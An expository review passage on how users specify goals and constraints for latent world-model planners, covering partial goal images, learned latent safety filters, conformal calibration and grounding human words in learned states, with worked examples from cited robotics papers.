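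Extra detail in the goal picture can cause serious problems in the kitchen. The cook's goal didn't specify whether the cup had tea in it, but suppose the only available photograph shows an empty cup. If the robot's cup contains tea and the encoder registers it, the planner reports that no plan exists, because none of the robot's three actions empties a cup. If the robot also knew how to pour, it would throw the tea away.

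World models have a milder version of this problem, because they minimise a distance rather than require an exact match. Irrelevant details still add to that distance and can outweigh relevant ones. Some newer models split the latent state into "slots", each meant to represent one object, and the planner in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) minimises the average squared distance over all the slots. Suppose there are two slots, one for the cup and one for the robot arm. One plan puts the cup exactly where the user wants it but leaves the arm at a squared distance of 3 from its position in the picture, for an average of (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. Another leaves both at a squared distance of 1, for an average of 1. The planner chooses the second plan, although the user cares only about the cup.

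With slots, one remedy could be to leave the arm's slot out of the average. *Slot-MPC* (2026) already divides the goal image into slots and compares them with the predicted ones. But someone would have to identify the arm's slot, which amounts to labelling it, and each slot would have to contain a single object. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* found that the slot-learning method VideoSAUR mixes features of one object into another's slot.

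Some researchers specify complete goals deliberately. In *Planning as Descent*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025) require a goal to specify everything about the final state, even if the user only cares where the objects end up. This lets them train without labels, since any state in a recording can serve as the goal of the actions that preceded it. Their system reached 95% success on tasks with one cube, compared with 68% for the best earlier method. Over-specification thus partly results from learning without human categories, and a user who wants to reduce it has to supply some information about which features matter.

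### Keeping what several pictures share

More pictures can supply that information. The user shows several boards that they would accept, and the encoder turns each into bits. The system keeps the bits that have the same value in every board and leaves the others open. This gives an ordinary partial goal that any PDDL planner can read, and the user still needs no dictionary of what the bits mean.

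AMA3+, the earlier version of Latplan, found preconditions in much the same way, and the weakness is the same. The method works only if the concept is a conjunction of bits, meaning a list of bits that must each have a particular value. Consider two codes with three bits, in which the user would accept four of the eight possible states:

| | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| States the user accepts | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
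| Bits they share | the first bit is 1 | none |
| States the resulting goal accepts | the same four | all eight |

The first set can be written as 1\*\*, where an asterisk marks a bit that can be 0 or 1. The second is a parity set, the codes with an even number of ones. With the second code, the goal is empty even when the set of examples is complete. The current state already satisfies an empty goal, so the planner returns a plan with no actions.

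Ordinary concepts can fail too, not only parity. Suppose the code stores the position of the blank in an 8-puzzle as a four-bit number, counting the cells from 0 at the top left to 8 at the bottom right. The user wants the blank anywhere in the top row, which means 0000, 0001 or 0010. These share only their first two bits, so the goal is 00\*\*, which also accepts 0011, the left-hand cell of the middle row. If the code instead has a separate bit for each of the nine cells, the examples share six false bits, one for each cell outside the top row. A goal requiring those six bits to be false is exactly right, because the blank must then be in the top row.

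Whether "top row" is a conjunction therefore depends on the encoder. Latplan's training favours codes in which actions have simple effects. This may help with some concepts, but it doesn't ensure that any particular human concept becomes a conjunction. The user can't tell in advance whether one will, because the bits have no names.

### Bits that agree by chance

Suppose the concept is a conjunction after all. The examples can still share bits that have nothing to do with it. If there are N irrelevant bits, each true with probability p and independent of the others, then in n examples the expected number that agree by chance is

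N(pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ).

The first term covers bits that are true in every example, and the second covers bits that are false in every example. For 100 irrelevant bits, this gives:

| Examples | Bits true half the time | Bits true a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 35 |
| 20 | less than 0.001 | 12 |
| 40 | less than 0.001 | 1.5 |

Ten examples are plenty if the bits are independent and equally likely to be true or false. If each bit is instead false with probability 0.9, ten examples leave about 35 surplus conditions, nearly all requiring some bit to be false. A state the user would accept meets all 35 with probability of about 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, so the goal excludes about 39 out of every 40 acceptable states. The user would need 44 examples to bring the expected number of surplus conditions below one.

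These calculations are illustrative, not measurements of Latplan, whose bits are neither independent nor equally likely to be true. They still suggest a trade-off. Latplan's sparse prior makes the code more stable by keeping idle bits mostly false, but mostly false bits are the ones that agree by chance. The problem comes from bits that are occasionally true, such as one that records an unusual tile position. A bit that is never true does no harm, because every state satisfies a condition that it be false.

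The problem can be worse than the table shows when bits depend on each other. If the cook takes all ten photographs with a full cup, any bits that record the tea will have the same values in every photograph, and taking more photographs of full cups won't change that. The user has to vary everything that doesn't matter, including details they may never have thought about.

### Covering part of the picture

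A user can also hide the parts of a goal picture that don't matter. In *Learning Visual Planning Models from Partially Observed Images*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2022) built RecPlan, which accepts goal images with some regions masked. They designed it for cameras with a blocked view, but a user could also mask regions whose final state is unimportant.

RecPlan's encoder sets each latent bit to true, false or unknown. It is trained on sequences of images with named actions, and masked pixels don't count towards the reconstruction error. Another network estimates how far the current state is from the goal. The search stops when the pixels of the decoded image are close enough to those of the goal image in the unmasked regions.

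Jin and colleagues tested RecPlan on three 8-puzzles, one with handwritten digits and two made from photographs. Each setting had 100 problems that each needed seven moves. Averaged over ten mask settings, including one with no masks, 97% to 98% of RecPlan's plans were valid, compared with 65% to 74% for the 2018 version of Latplan. The gap was widest for the digit puzzle with the largest masks, where RecPlan scored 95% and Latplan 19%.

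The experiment is better evidence for planning with an obstructed view than for planning with partial goals. Jin and colleagues placed the masks at random, and most were 3 × 3 pixels on tiles of 14 × 14, so the visible pixels were usually enough to identify the whole board. Even the largest setting, five masks of 12 × 12 pixels, covered at most 41% of the image. To specify only tiles 0, 1 and 2, a user would have to cover the other six of the nine cells, or 67% of the image. RecPlan's training also used masks of the same number and size as those in the goal images, and a user's masks might look quite different.

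Masks suit that request because each tile's correct place is a fixed region of the picture. They are less useful when the requirement isn't tied to a region. The cook could mask the inside of the cup to leave the tea unspecified, but couldn't ask for the cup to be anywhere on the table, because any picture that shows the cup also shows where it is.

### Completing the goal from the current scene

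A more recent solution starts from a partial description of the goal and fills in the rest. In *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) use simulated laser scans instead of photographs. The user gives an object's target position as coordinates, and a small network combines these with the current latent state to produce a goal latent. They explain that the target alone can't determine a latent state, because the encoder represents the whole scene and the target fixes only a few coordinates.

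On the cube task, the target does not specify the position of the robot arm. One model succeeded in 72% of trials when the network received only the target, and in 82% when it also received the current state. With a full scan of the goal, it succeeded in 84%. In the three other tasks, the target specified the position of everything that could move, and adding the current state made little difference. The evidence that filling in the scene helps therefore comes from one task, and the benefit was smaller in other configurations of that task.

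In the kitchen, this method would probably save the tea, because the current scene has a full cup and the completed goal would have one too. But the planner still aims at a single complete state, with each missing detail filled in by a guess. If several outcomes are plausible, the network may predict their average, which may not match any real scene. Someone also has to choose the coordinates beforehand and annotate the training data with them, so the method uses part of the approach that fixes the words before learning.

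Strohm and colleagues produce the goal latent from a sentence instead. On tasks where the agent only has to move to a named zone, their planner succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 100% for a goal image. The user can leave any detail out of the sentence, but the network still turns it into one complete latent state, which fills in the unspecified details here too.

Even a partial goal applies only to the end of the plan, so it can't stop the robot from lighting the burner while the cup is still on the stove. Intermediate pictures, like those supplied to V-JEPA 2-AC, can make a plan pass through a particular state but can't make it avoid one, so the user would have to show the system what to avoid.

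## Giving constraints as examples of what to avoid

Suppose the cook photographs a cup on a lit burner several times and labels each photograph a failure. A system can learn from these photographs which latent states to avoid, and so enforce a constraint that nobody has written down. Andrea Bajcsy's research group at Carnegie Mellon University has built several such systems, and sees labelled examples as the practical way to specify hazards that people can recognise but can't define.

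### Hazards that are easy to recognise

Engineers usually write a robot's safety constraint as a signed distance, a number that is positive outside the forbidden region and negative inside it. This works well for keeping a car away from a wall. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) point out that a household robot must also avoid overflowing coffee, broken dishes and spilled sweets. Writing down the distance to a spill would be extremely hard, even for someone who knew the position of every sweet in the bag. But anyone can tell from a camera image whether there are sweets on the table.

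What counts as safe can also depend on personal preference. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone, which some people will let fly faster near them than others. In its method, a person watches the robot and stops each run when the robot first looks unsafe.

The user still supplies at least one human word, "failure", and a system can attach it to the wrong set of latent states. This approach is therefore open to labelling errors as well as grounding errors.

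### The latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy start from a world model and a collection of images labelled as safe or failed. The encoder turns each image into a latent state z. A small network, the failure classifier, then learns to give a number ℓ(z) that is positive for safe states and negative for failed ones. The failure set is

F = {z : ℓ(z) < 0}.

Checking that the next state is outside F isn't enough. If a robot yanks up the closed end of an open bag, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, although none has fallen yet. The system therefore also learns a safety value function V(z), which is the lowest value ℓ will ever reach if the robot acts as safely as possible from now on. When V is negative, as Cao and Bansal put it in *When World Models Lie* (2026), the system is "doomed to fail". The function satisfies the equation

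V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)},

where z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. In words, the value of a state is the lower of two numbers: how safe the state is now, and the value of the best state the robot can reach next. V appears on both sides, which makes this a fixed-point equation. It comes from a branch of control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

A bag of sweets with only three states shows how it works:

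| State | ℓ | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Still: the gripper holds the bag on the table | 1 | still, yanked |
| Yanked: the sweets are sliding but none has fallen | 1 | spilled |
| Spilled | −1 | spilled |

The value of "spilled" is −1. The value of "yanked" is min{1, −1} = −1, although the classifier rates that state as safe. For "still" the equation becomes V = min{1, max(V, −1)}, and every number from −1 to 1 satisfies it. To get a single answer, Nakamura and his co-authors add a discount factor γ, slightly below 1:

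V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}.

With γ = 0.9, the values are 1 for "still", 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for "yanked" and −1 for "spilled". The robot may hold the bag but must not yank it.

Real latent states are far too large for a table like this. The latent state for the real bag of sweets has nearly 100,000 numbers. The system therefore approximates V by reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. It uses only the world model's predictions, so the robot spills nothing more at this stage. In the same process, the system trains a fallback policy to choose the action with the highest value.

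In use, another controller proposes each action. It can be a planner, a trained policy or a person steering by remote control. The filter predicts the next state z′ and allows the action if V(z′) > ε, where ε is a small margin for error. Otherwise the robot carries out the fallback action.

The result resembles PDDL's "always" constraint, applied to one action at a time instead of a whole plan. Unlike "always", the filter is still useful if the cup is already on a lit burner when the robot arrives, because it checks only the state after the action and can allow the robot to take the cup off.

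### Tests with a car, blocks and a bag of sweets

The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Nakamura and colleagues chose 250 starting points from which the car could stay safe. Their fallback policy, which used camera images and the car's heading, succeeded from 240 of them. A version given the car's exact position succeeded from 246.

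In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The unfiltered policy toppled at least one in 36% of 50 runs. With the filter, this fell to 20%, and safe lifts rose from 64% to 80%. The value function matters because it can warn of a failure earlier than the classifier. In one recorded sequence, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over.

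The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The researchers recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills, and labelled the images by hand. They then trained a policy to lift the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one sweet. A well-trained policy did equally well with and without the filter.

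Fifteen runs is a small sample, but the drop is large, and the filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two of three kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and his co-authors suspect that the encoder represented the bags similarly but the world model couldn't predict how the new ones would move.

### What the examples have to include

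The filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so somebody has to record failures. Recording them is acceptable for sweets, but less so for crashes or fires.

Leaving a hazard out of the training data can make the safety filter dangerously optimistic. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model for a simulated car without any recordings of it entering one of two forbidden regions. The model then predicted that a car driving into that region would jump to a safe place. A value function learned from such predictions would treat the region as harmless. To prevent this, they train several predictors and count a state as a failure if their predictions for it differ too much. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal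 Inference*, object that this can be too cautious, because it also keeps the robot out of unfamiliar states that are harmless.

The images also need labels, and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suggested that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, might provide them. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested eleven of these models on 250 failed and 250 safe scenes. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures. Another recognised 85.6%, but it also classed 64% of the safe scenes as failures. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained their own filters using the simulator's object positions instead.

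Yes-or-no labels are much easier to give than a distance to failure for every image, but they have a cost. A classifier trained on them jumps sharply from safe to failed, so V barely changes until the robot is close to the boundary, and then the filter takes over completely. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that this prevented spills but often left the bag on the table. They made two changes. They trained the classifier to change gradually between safe and failed examples, using the same labels, and they replaced the takeover with the smallest correction that stops V from falling too fast. The table covers 60 runs with each filter:

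| Filter | Spilled | Bag not lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Gradual classifier, full takeover | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Sharp classifier, small corrections | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual classifier, small corrections | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Either change alone left the success rate where it was without a filter.

### One forbidden picture at run time

Each of these filters enforces only the constraint it was trained on. If the cook decides tomorrow that the cup must also stay away from the sink, someone has to label new images and train a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user supply a constraint while the robot is in use, as a single image of a forbidden state.

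The encoder turns the user's image into a latent state c. A failure is then any state that is similar enough to c. Comparing raw latent states doesn't work well, because they differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the hazard. AnySafe therefore passes both through another small network, the projector p, and compares the results by cosine similarity,

sim(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The classifier's output is replaced by

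ℓ(z; c) = −sim(p(z), p(c)),

and the failure set contains every z for which ℓ(z; c) ≤ δ, where δ is a threshold. The value function also takes c as an input. During training, AnySafe picks images at random from the world model's data and treats each as if a user had forbidden it, so a new picture requires no new training.

The projector determines which features matter. For the car, Agrawal and his co-authors trained it on pairs of images with a similarity score based on the distance between the two positions, so the car's heading doesn't count. In the kitchen, if the projector were trained on the cup's position and the burner's state, a picture of a full cup on a lit burner would also forbid an empty cup there. This removes the irrelevant details that cause trouble in goal pictures, but someone has to choose the relevant features beforehand and label the training data with them. AnySafe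 lists this need for detailed labels as a limitation, along with the lack of evidence that the method works on images unlike those in the world model's training data.

Tabbara and his co-authors let the user name the hazard instead, with instructions such as "avoid the milk box". In one simulated task, their filter reduced the share of runs with collisions from 76% to 46%. However, the robot completed its task in only 40% of runs with the filter, compared with 100% without it. They state that the filter gives no guarantee.

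### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

The threshold δ determines how close the robot may come to the forbidden picture. Conformal calibration uses held-out examples to set δ so that the average miss rate stays below a chosen level α.

Suppose a person marks nine pairs of images as showing the same hazard. The score of each pair is minus its similarity, and in order the scores are

−0.97, −0.95, −0.94, −0.92, −0.90, −0.88, −0.85, −0.81, −0.64.

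Suppose a tenth pair also shows a shared hazard. If it comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. With probability 8/10 it takes one of the first eight places, so it is no higher than −0.81, the eighth-smallest of the known scores. Setting δ = −0.81 therefore gives a miss rate of 20% for a new pair.

The same argument works for any number N of examples. The k-th smallest score catches a new case with probability k/(N + 1), or more if there are ties. To make this at least 1 − α, take

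k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 10% miss rate, k is 9 and the threshold moves to −0.64, so the robot must keep further away. For 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores. At least 19 examples are necessary for 5%, and 199 for 0.5%.

The miss rate holds even if the projector is poor. However, the similarities of the matching pairs are then more scattered, so the threshold has to be looser and the filter refuses more safe actions.

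The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give a lower catch rate. With nine examples and k = 8, there is about a 7% chance that the threshold will catch fewer than 60% of new cases. The catch rate varies less with larger calibration sets.

The guarantee also depends on the new case being exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Successive moments in one run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Feldman and colleagues avoid this problem by using only one state from each unsafe run, the one at which the person stopped it. The guarantee then applies to whole runs, and the system fails to warn in at most a chosen share of the runs that become unsafe. The assumption can also break when a planner chooses the actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters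 for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calibrates its filters on random actions and leaves extending the guarantee to a planner's actions for future work.

### How well AnySafe works

Agrawal and his co-authors tested AnySafe on the simulated car with 50 different forbidden images. The table compares it with a filter trained for one fixed region and tested only on that region. A state is unsafe if the car can't avoid the forbidden region from there.

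| Filter | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed region, from images | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |
| Any region, from exact positions | 5.0% | 98.8% |

AnySafe's fallback policy was about as good as the specialised one, but it classified unsafe states as safe twice as often. Calibration also gave control over how close the car came to the hazard. When the calibration labels counted positions within 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres as the same hazard, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres respectively.

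They then tried it on a real Franka robot arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush. The user's picture showed the objects in a place where they must not end up. The researchers recorded 30 sweeps towards such places and replayed them through the filter. The objects were inside the forbidden distance in fewer than 2% of states. Three fixed filters, each trained for its own region of the table, did worse, and none detected a forbidden place between two of the regions.

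The guarantee has a gap, which Agrawal and colleagues point out. Calibration covers the similarity measure, but the filter compares δ with the learned value function V. They prove that this comparison would be correct if V were exact, because subtracting δ from ℓ everywhere just subtracts δ from V. But reinforcement learning only approximates V, and they assume the errors are small. In the car test they set α to 0.5%, yet the filter judged 8.2% of unsafe states safe. These figures count different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure the error in V, but the 8.2% figure is much closer to what a user would want to know.

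Huriot and colleagues try to correct for errors in V while the robot is running. After each step, their method compares the value it predicted with a new estimate based on the next observation. An error is a step on which the prediction was too high by more than the current allowance. The allowance depends on a number α_t, which they update by the rule

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower α_t makes the filter stricter. With α = 0.1, one error lowers α_t by 0.9λ and each step without an error raises it by 0.1λ, so it stays level only if errors occur on one step in ten. This holds even though the steps aren't exchangeable. But it is a long-run average, and the new estimate also comes from the learned V, so it doesn't bound the number of actual accidents.

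### Why constraints are harder than goals

A planner satisfies a goal by reaching any one of the results that the user would accept. To satisfy a constraint, it has to avoid every hazard the user had in mind, at every step. A learned goal is therefore good enough if it covers only acceptable results and the robot can reach one of them, but a learned failure set has to cover all the hazards. The same mistake has different consequences for the two:

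| Mistake in what the system learned | Effect on a goal | Effect on a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| An extra condition | Fewer results count, so the plan may be longer or may not exist | Fewer hazards count, so the planner may allow a dangerous plan |
| A missing condition | The plan may end in an unacceptable result | The planner refuses some safe plans |

Suppose the cook's photographs of a cup on a lit burner all happen to show a full cup, and the system keeps whatever they have in common. It learns to avoid only states in which on(cup, stove), lit(stove) and full(cup) are all true. When the robot next finds an empty cup on the stove, it can light the burner before moving the cup. That plan has no more steps than the safe one, so the planner may well choose it.

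If the cook wanted a full cup on a lit burner, or didn't mind whether it was full, the extra condition would do little harm. At worst the planner would report that it had found no plan, and the cook would know something was wrong. An incomplete failure set produces no such message, so the cook may learn of the gap only from a scorched cup. In the earlier example where most bits were false, a failure set learned from ten pictures would let through about 39 of every 40 hazards.

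The difference also affects how many pictures the user needs. A goal needs only one picture of an acceptable result, provided the robot can reach it, but a picture of a hazard covers only the states that resemble it. A cup on the back burner may not look much like a cup on the front one. Feldman and his co-authors build their failure set as a union of regions, one around each recorded failure, so if the regions stay the same size, a new example can enlarge the set but never shrink it.

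Conformal calibration suits constraints because it fixes the share of hazards that the filter may miss, but it does not limit false alarms, which can be numerous. Mootz and colleagues calibrated three filters for a simulated maze to miss 2% of hazards, and the filters rejected between 16% and 32% of safe actions. A low average miss rate can also hide a high rate for one kind of hazard. One of the filters missed 1.8% of hazards overall but 15% of those caused by a movable block, because its latent state did not record where the block was. A stricter threshold would have caught more of these hazards, but the filter would also have rejected the same actions when the block was out of the way.

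## Attaching human words to states after learning

A cook who labels photographs of accidents teaches the system one word, "failure". Teaching it "cup on stove" and "burner lit" separately would be more useful, because they could then be combined in any instruction. The learned code can stay as it is. Someone only has to supply a way to tell which latent states each word applies to.

### The case for a shared language

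Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) that people need words for a system's states to communicate with it, whatever representation it uses for its own reasoning. They leave open whether intelligent machines must reason in symbols. They consider two alternatives to words. The first is for people to learn to read the machine's internal representation, which Kambhampati and colleagues call "a rather poor way for us to design our future". The second is for people and machines to exchange raw data, such as images, videos and recorded movements. Kambhampati and colleagues expect this to fail in complex tasks because studying recordings takes too much mental effort, and they suspect that people developed language for the same reason.

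The argument is strongest for knowledge that people can already put into words. A demonstration is a good way to show a robot how to grip a cup. A user could also teach the rule "never light the burner under the cup" by repeatedly picking the better of two recorded runs, but one sentence is enough. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want words in addition to pictures and demonstrations.

Kambhampati and colleagues don't expect the machine's own symbols to serve as the words people use to state goals and constraints. They say the symbols learned by some systems, including those built by Konidaris and his co-authors and by Bonet and Geffner, may make no sense to people. The vocabulary has to come from people, and the system should apply each word as its user would. Some useful words may not exist yet. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a machine with superhuman abilities might have to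 teach people new concepts, and *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarises work by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who argue that existing vocabulary isn't enough for understanding AI.

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca* is a position paper and reports no new experiments. The best evidence for its position comes from a system the same group had already built.

### Explaining a plan in the user's words

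*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a system that explains why it chose one plan over another. The user proposes an alternative plan, called a foil, and the system explains why the foil fails or has a higher cost. The planner's internal model can be a neural network or a simulator, as long as the system can try out actions in it.

One of Sreedharan and colleagues' examples comes from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the character has to reach a key. In the system's plan, the character jumps over a skull, and the plan costs 20. In one foil, the character walks left into the skull instead. The system's explanation is that "move left" failed because its precondition skull-not-on-left was false. In another foil, the character attacks the skull, an action the researchers added for illustration. This foil works, but the system's explanation is that attacking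 with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

To get the words, the system asks the user for a list of concepts that seem relevant. For each concept, it trains a classifier on examples of states where the concept is true and states where it is false. Running all the classifiers on a state produces a list of named facts, like the hand-written descriptions of the kitchen.

The system then looks for the missing precondition by elimination. Suppose the cook asks why the robot doesn't put the cup on the table without lifting it first. The action put-down fails at the start, when on(cup, table), holding(cup) and lit(stove) are all false, so any of the three could be the missing precondition. The system samples other states and tries put-down in each. The action succeeds in a state where holding(cup) is true and the other two are false, so neither of those two can be a precondition. That leaves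 holding(cup), and the system answers that the robot wasn't holding the cup.

If this process eliminates every concept, the system reports that the user's vocabulary is missing a word. Sreedharan and colleagues take the samples from random walks that start at states in the plan or the foil, so the resulting model is local and may be wrong about states further away.

The system handles costs similarly. It finds the lowest cost it has observed for an action when all the concepts in a given set were true, which is why its answers give costs as "at least" some amount. It looks for small sets of concepts whose minimum costs, added up over the foil, exceed the cost of the original plan.

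### How confident the system is

A concept can survive elimination simply because it is nearly always true. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate the probability that each surviving concept really is a precondition. Let P be that probability before the system looks at a new state, and let p be the share of all states in which the concept is true. If the action succeeds in the new state and the concept is true there, the updated probability is

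P / (P + p(1 − P)).

If the confidence P starts at one half, it rises to 1/(1 + pⁿ) after n such states, where p is the fraction of all states in which the concept is true. For a concept that is true in half of all states, ten such states raise the confidence to 99.9%. For one that is true in 99.9% of states, a hundred raise it to only 52.5%. The full formula also allows for mistakes by the classifiers.

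Sreedharan and colleagues simplified the calculation in their experiments by assuming that the concepts were independent. They acknowledge that many of the concepts people supplied were correlated and that some described the same thing.

### Tests with games and people

Besides Montezuma's Revenge, the experiments used two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. In one, the player should first turn on a switch, and in the other, pushing the box from certain cells costs more. The system also considered the negation of every concept.

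| Game | Concepts | Average classifier accuracy | Confidence in the correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, screen 1 (three foils) | 10 | 99.72% (both screens) | just over 0.5 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, screen 4 (one foil) | 10 | 99.72% (both screens) | 0.86 |
| Sokoban with a switch | 18 | 99.46% | 0.9996 |
| Sokoban with costly cells | 32 | 99.34% | 0.998 |

The system found the correct explanation every time. The formula gave low confidence on screen 1 because the missing preconditions there were negations such as "not on the rope", which are true in most states. Giving only explanations with a confidence above 0.9 would have excluded all four correct ones for Montezuma's Revenge.

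We can learn little from these tests about how much work the user would have to do. Sreedharan and colleagues chose the Montezuma concepts themselves. For Sokoban, they asked 13 students who had tried the game for concepts, then wrote a program to find examples of each one. Most Montezuma concepts had about 600 positive examples and twice as many negative ones, far more than a cook would want to label by hand. The Sokoban concepts had around 200 positive examples on average.

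They also tested the explanations on people, and 19 of 20 participants found it more useful to hear which precondition was missing than to hear only which action had failed. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the explanation with concepts according to the main text, but the appendix gives 14. If the true figure is 14, the evidence is weak, because 20 people choosing at random would reach 14 or more about 6% of the time.

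In another study, people played the switch version of Sokoban and saw an explanation whenever they made an invalid move. One group read the missing precondition, while the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affect a trained AI player's moves.

| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition in words | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
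| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The highlighted area always included the switch, so the map showed where the problem was but not what it was. This supports the argument for words over pictures, although the evidence comes from one simple game, one kind of picture and participants who were all graduate students.

### From explanations to instructions

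The same classifiers could let a user give instructions. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) does this with a system called PRESCA. Its agent has to deliver a ladder in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and can either build one from a plank or repair a broken one from a storage area. A user who wants the agent to stay out of the storage area asks it to avoid every state in which `in_storage_area` is true.

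If the word is new, PRESCA learns it by showing the user states and asking whether the concept is present. Most concepts are present in few states, so asking about random ones would waste many questions. PRESCA instead chooses states using causal links between the new concept and words it already knows. For example, the agent can pick up a broken ladder only inside the storage area, so the state just before it gets one must be a positive example of being in the storage area, and states a few steps away probably are too. PRESCA keeps the new word for later users. It trains an agent by reinforcement learning instead of searching for a plan, and it currently supports only instructions to avoid something.

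With suitable classifiers, the cook could write the original request for a planner like Latplan:

```
(:goal (and (cup-on-table) (burner-lit)))
(:constraints (always (not (and (cup-on-stove) (burner-lit)))))
```

This looks like ordinary PDDL, but each name stands for a classifier that takes the whole latent state as input, so no single bit needs to mean "burner lit".

The simplest way to plan with such conditions is to test every state during the search. The planner applies a learned action, computes the next latent state and runs the classifiers on it. It discards any state that violates the constraint and stops when a remaining state satisfies the goal. STRIPS-WM's breadth-first search would need only this change, and it would still find a shortest plan among those the classifiers accept.

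Faster planners such as Fast Downward use the action descriptions to estimate how far each state is from the goal. They need a goal made of facts that actions can add or delete, so a test that only recognizes goal states is not enough. No learned action adds "cup-on-table", and a neural-network classifier for it doesn't show which bits to change to get closer to the goal.

One solution is to convert the classifier into lists of bits. In the earlier example where a four-bit number stored the position of the blank in an 8-puzzle, "top row" becomes two lists, 000\* and 0010. The planner can then have one artificial "finish" action for each list. This is impractical for some concepts, such as "an even number of true bits", which needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ lists for n bits, or 524,288 for 20 bits.

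Sreedharan and colleagues prove that any precondition written as a formula over named concepts can be rewritten as a simple conjunction if the system treats combinations such as "A or B" as new concepts. But the planner would still need to know how actions change these concepts. *Bridging the Gap* estimates only preconditions and costs, and only near the plan under discussion, so its model can be used to explain why a plan fails but isn't enough on its own to find a new one.

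World models that search over real-valued states are easier to adapt to instructions in words, because their planners can score a predicted future with any function. *Grounded World Model* (2026) predicts in the latent space of an existing video-and-language model, which can compare each imagined future with a sentence. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a critic scores each step of an imagined plan against the user's sentence. Breaking the instruction into stages can also help. When Strohm and colleagues gave their planner one sentence for each stage of a push instead of one for the whole task, success on the harder pushing tasks rose from 4% to 25%, about the same as with a goal picture.

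### Translating the plan before the agent acts

A user could also check a plan by reading a description of it. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) built a translator called Somniloquy for this purpose. It works with the Dreamer family of world models, which includes DreamerV3. They want translations to cover expected states as well as actions. If a household robot announces only that it will wipe the table, its owner doesn't know what will happen to the objects on it.

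Training the translator requires latent states paired with correct descriptions. For each environment, Barker and Leonetti wrote a program, called a narrator, that reads the simulator's true state and describes what happened. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns to produce the same text from the latent states. By default, this training also adjusts the world model to make its states easier to translate. When Barker and Leonetti prevented this adjustment, the translations were about as good, which suggests that words can be attached without changing how the world model represents states.

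To test the translations, Somniloquy described a 16-step plan before the agent acted. The agent then carried out the plan, and the narrator described what actually happened. BLEU-4 measured the similarity of the two descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how many runs of one to four words they shared. Scores were consistently high in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, but lower and more variable in AI2THOR, a realistic simulation of a home.

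BLEU-4 is a forgiving measure for this purpose. A 20-word description with one wrong word in the middle, such as "lit" instead of "unlit", still scores about 0.86. When there is a mismatch, Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that they can't tell whether the translator misdescribed the plan or the world model mispredicted its outcome. They also tested a grid with random teleporters, where they translated 30 imagined plans from each starting point and compared how often each outcome appeared with its true probability. The two matched only approximately.

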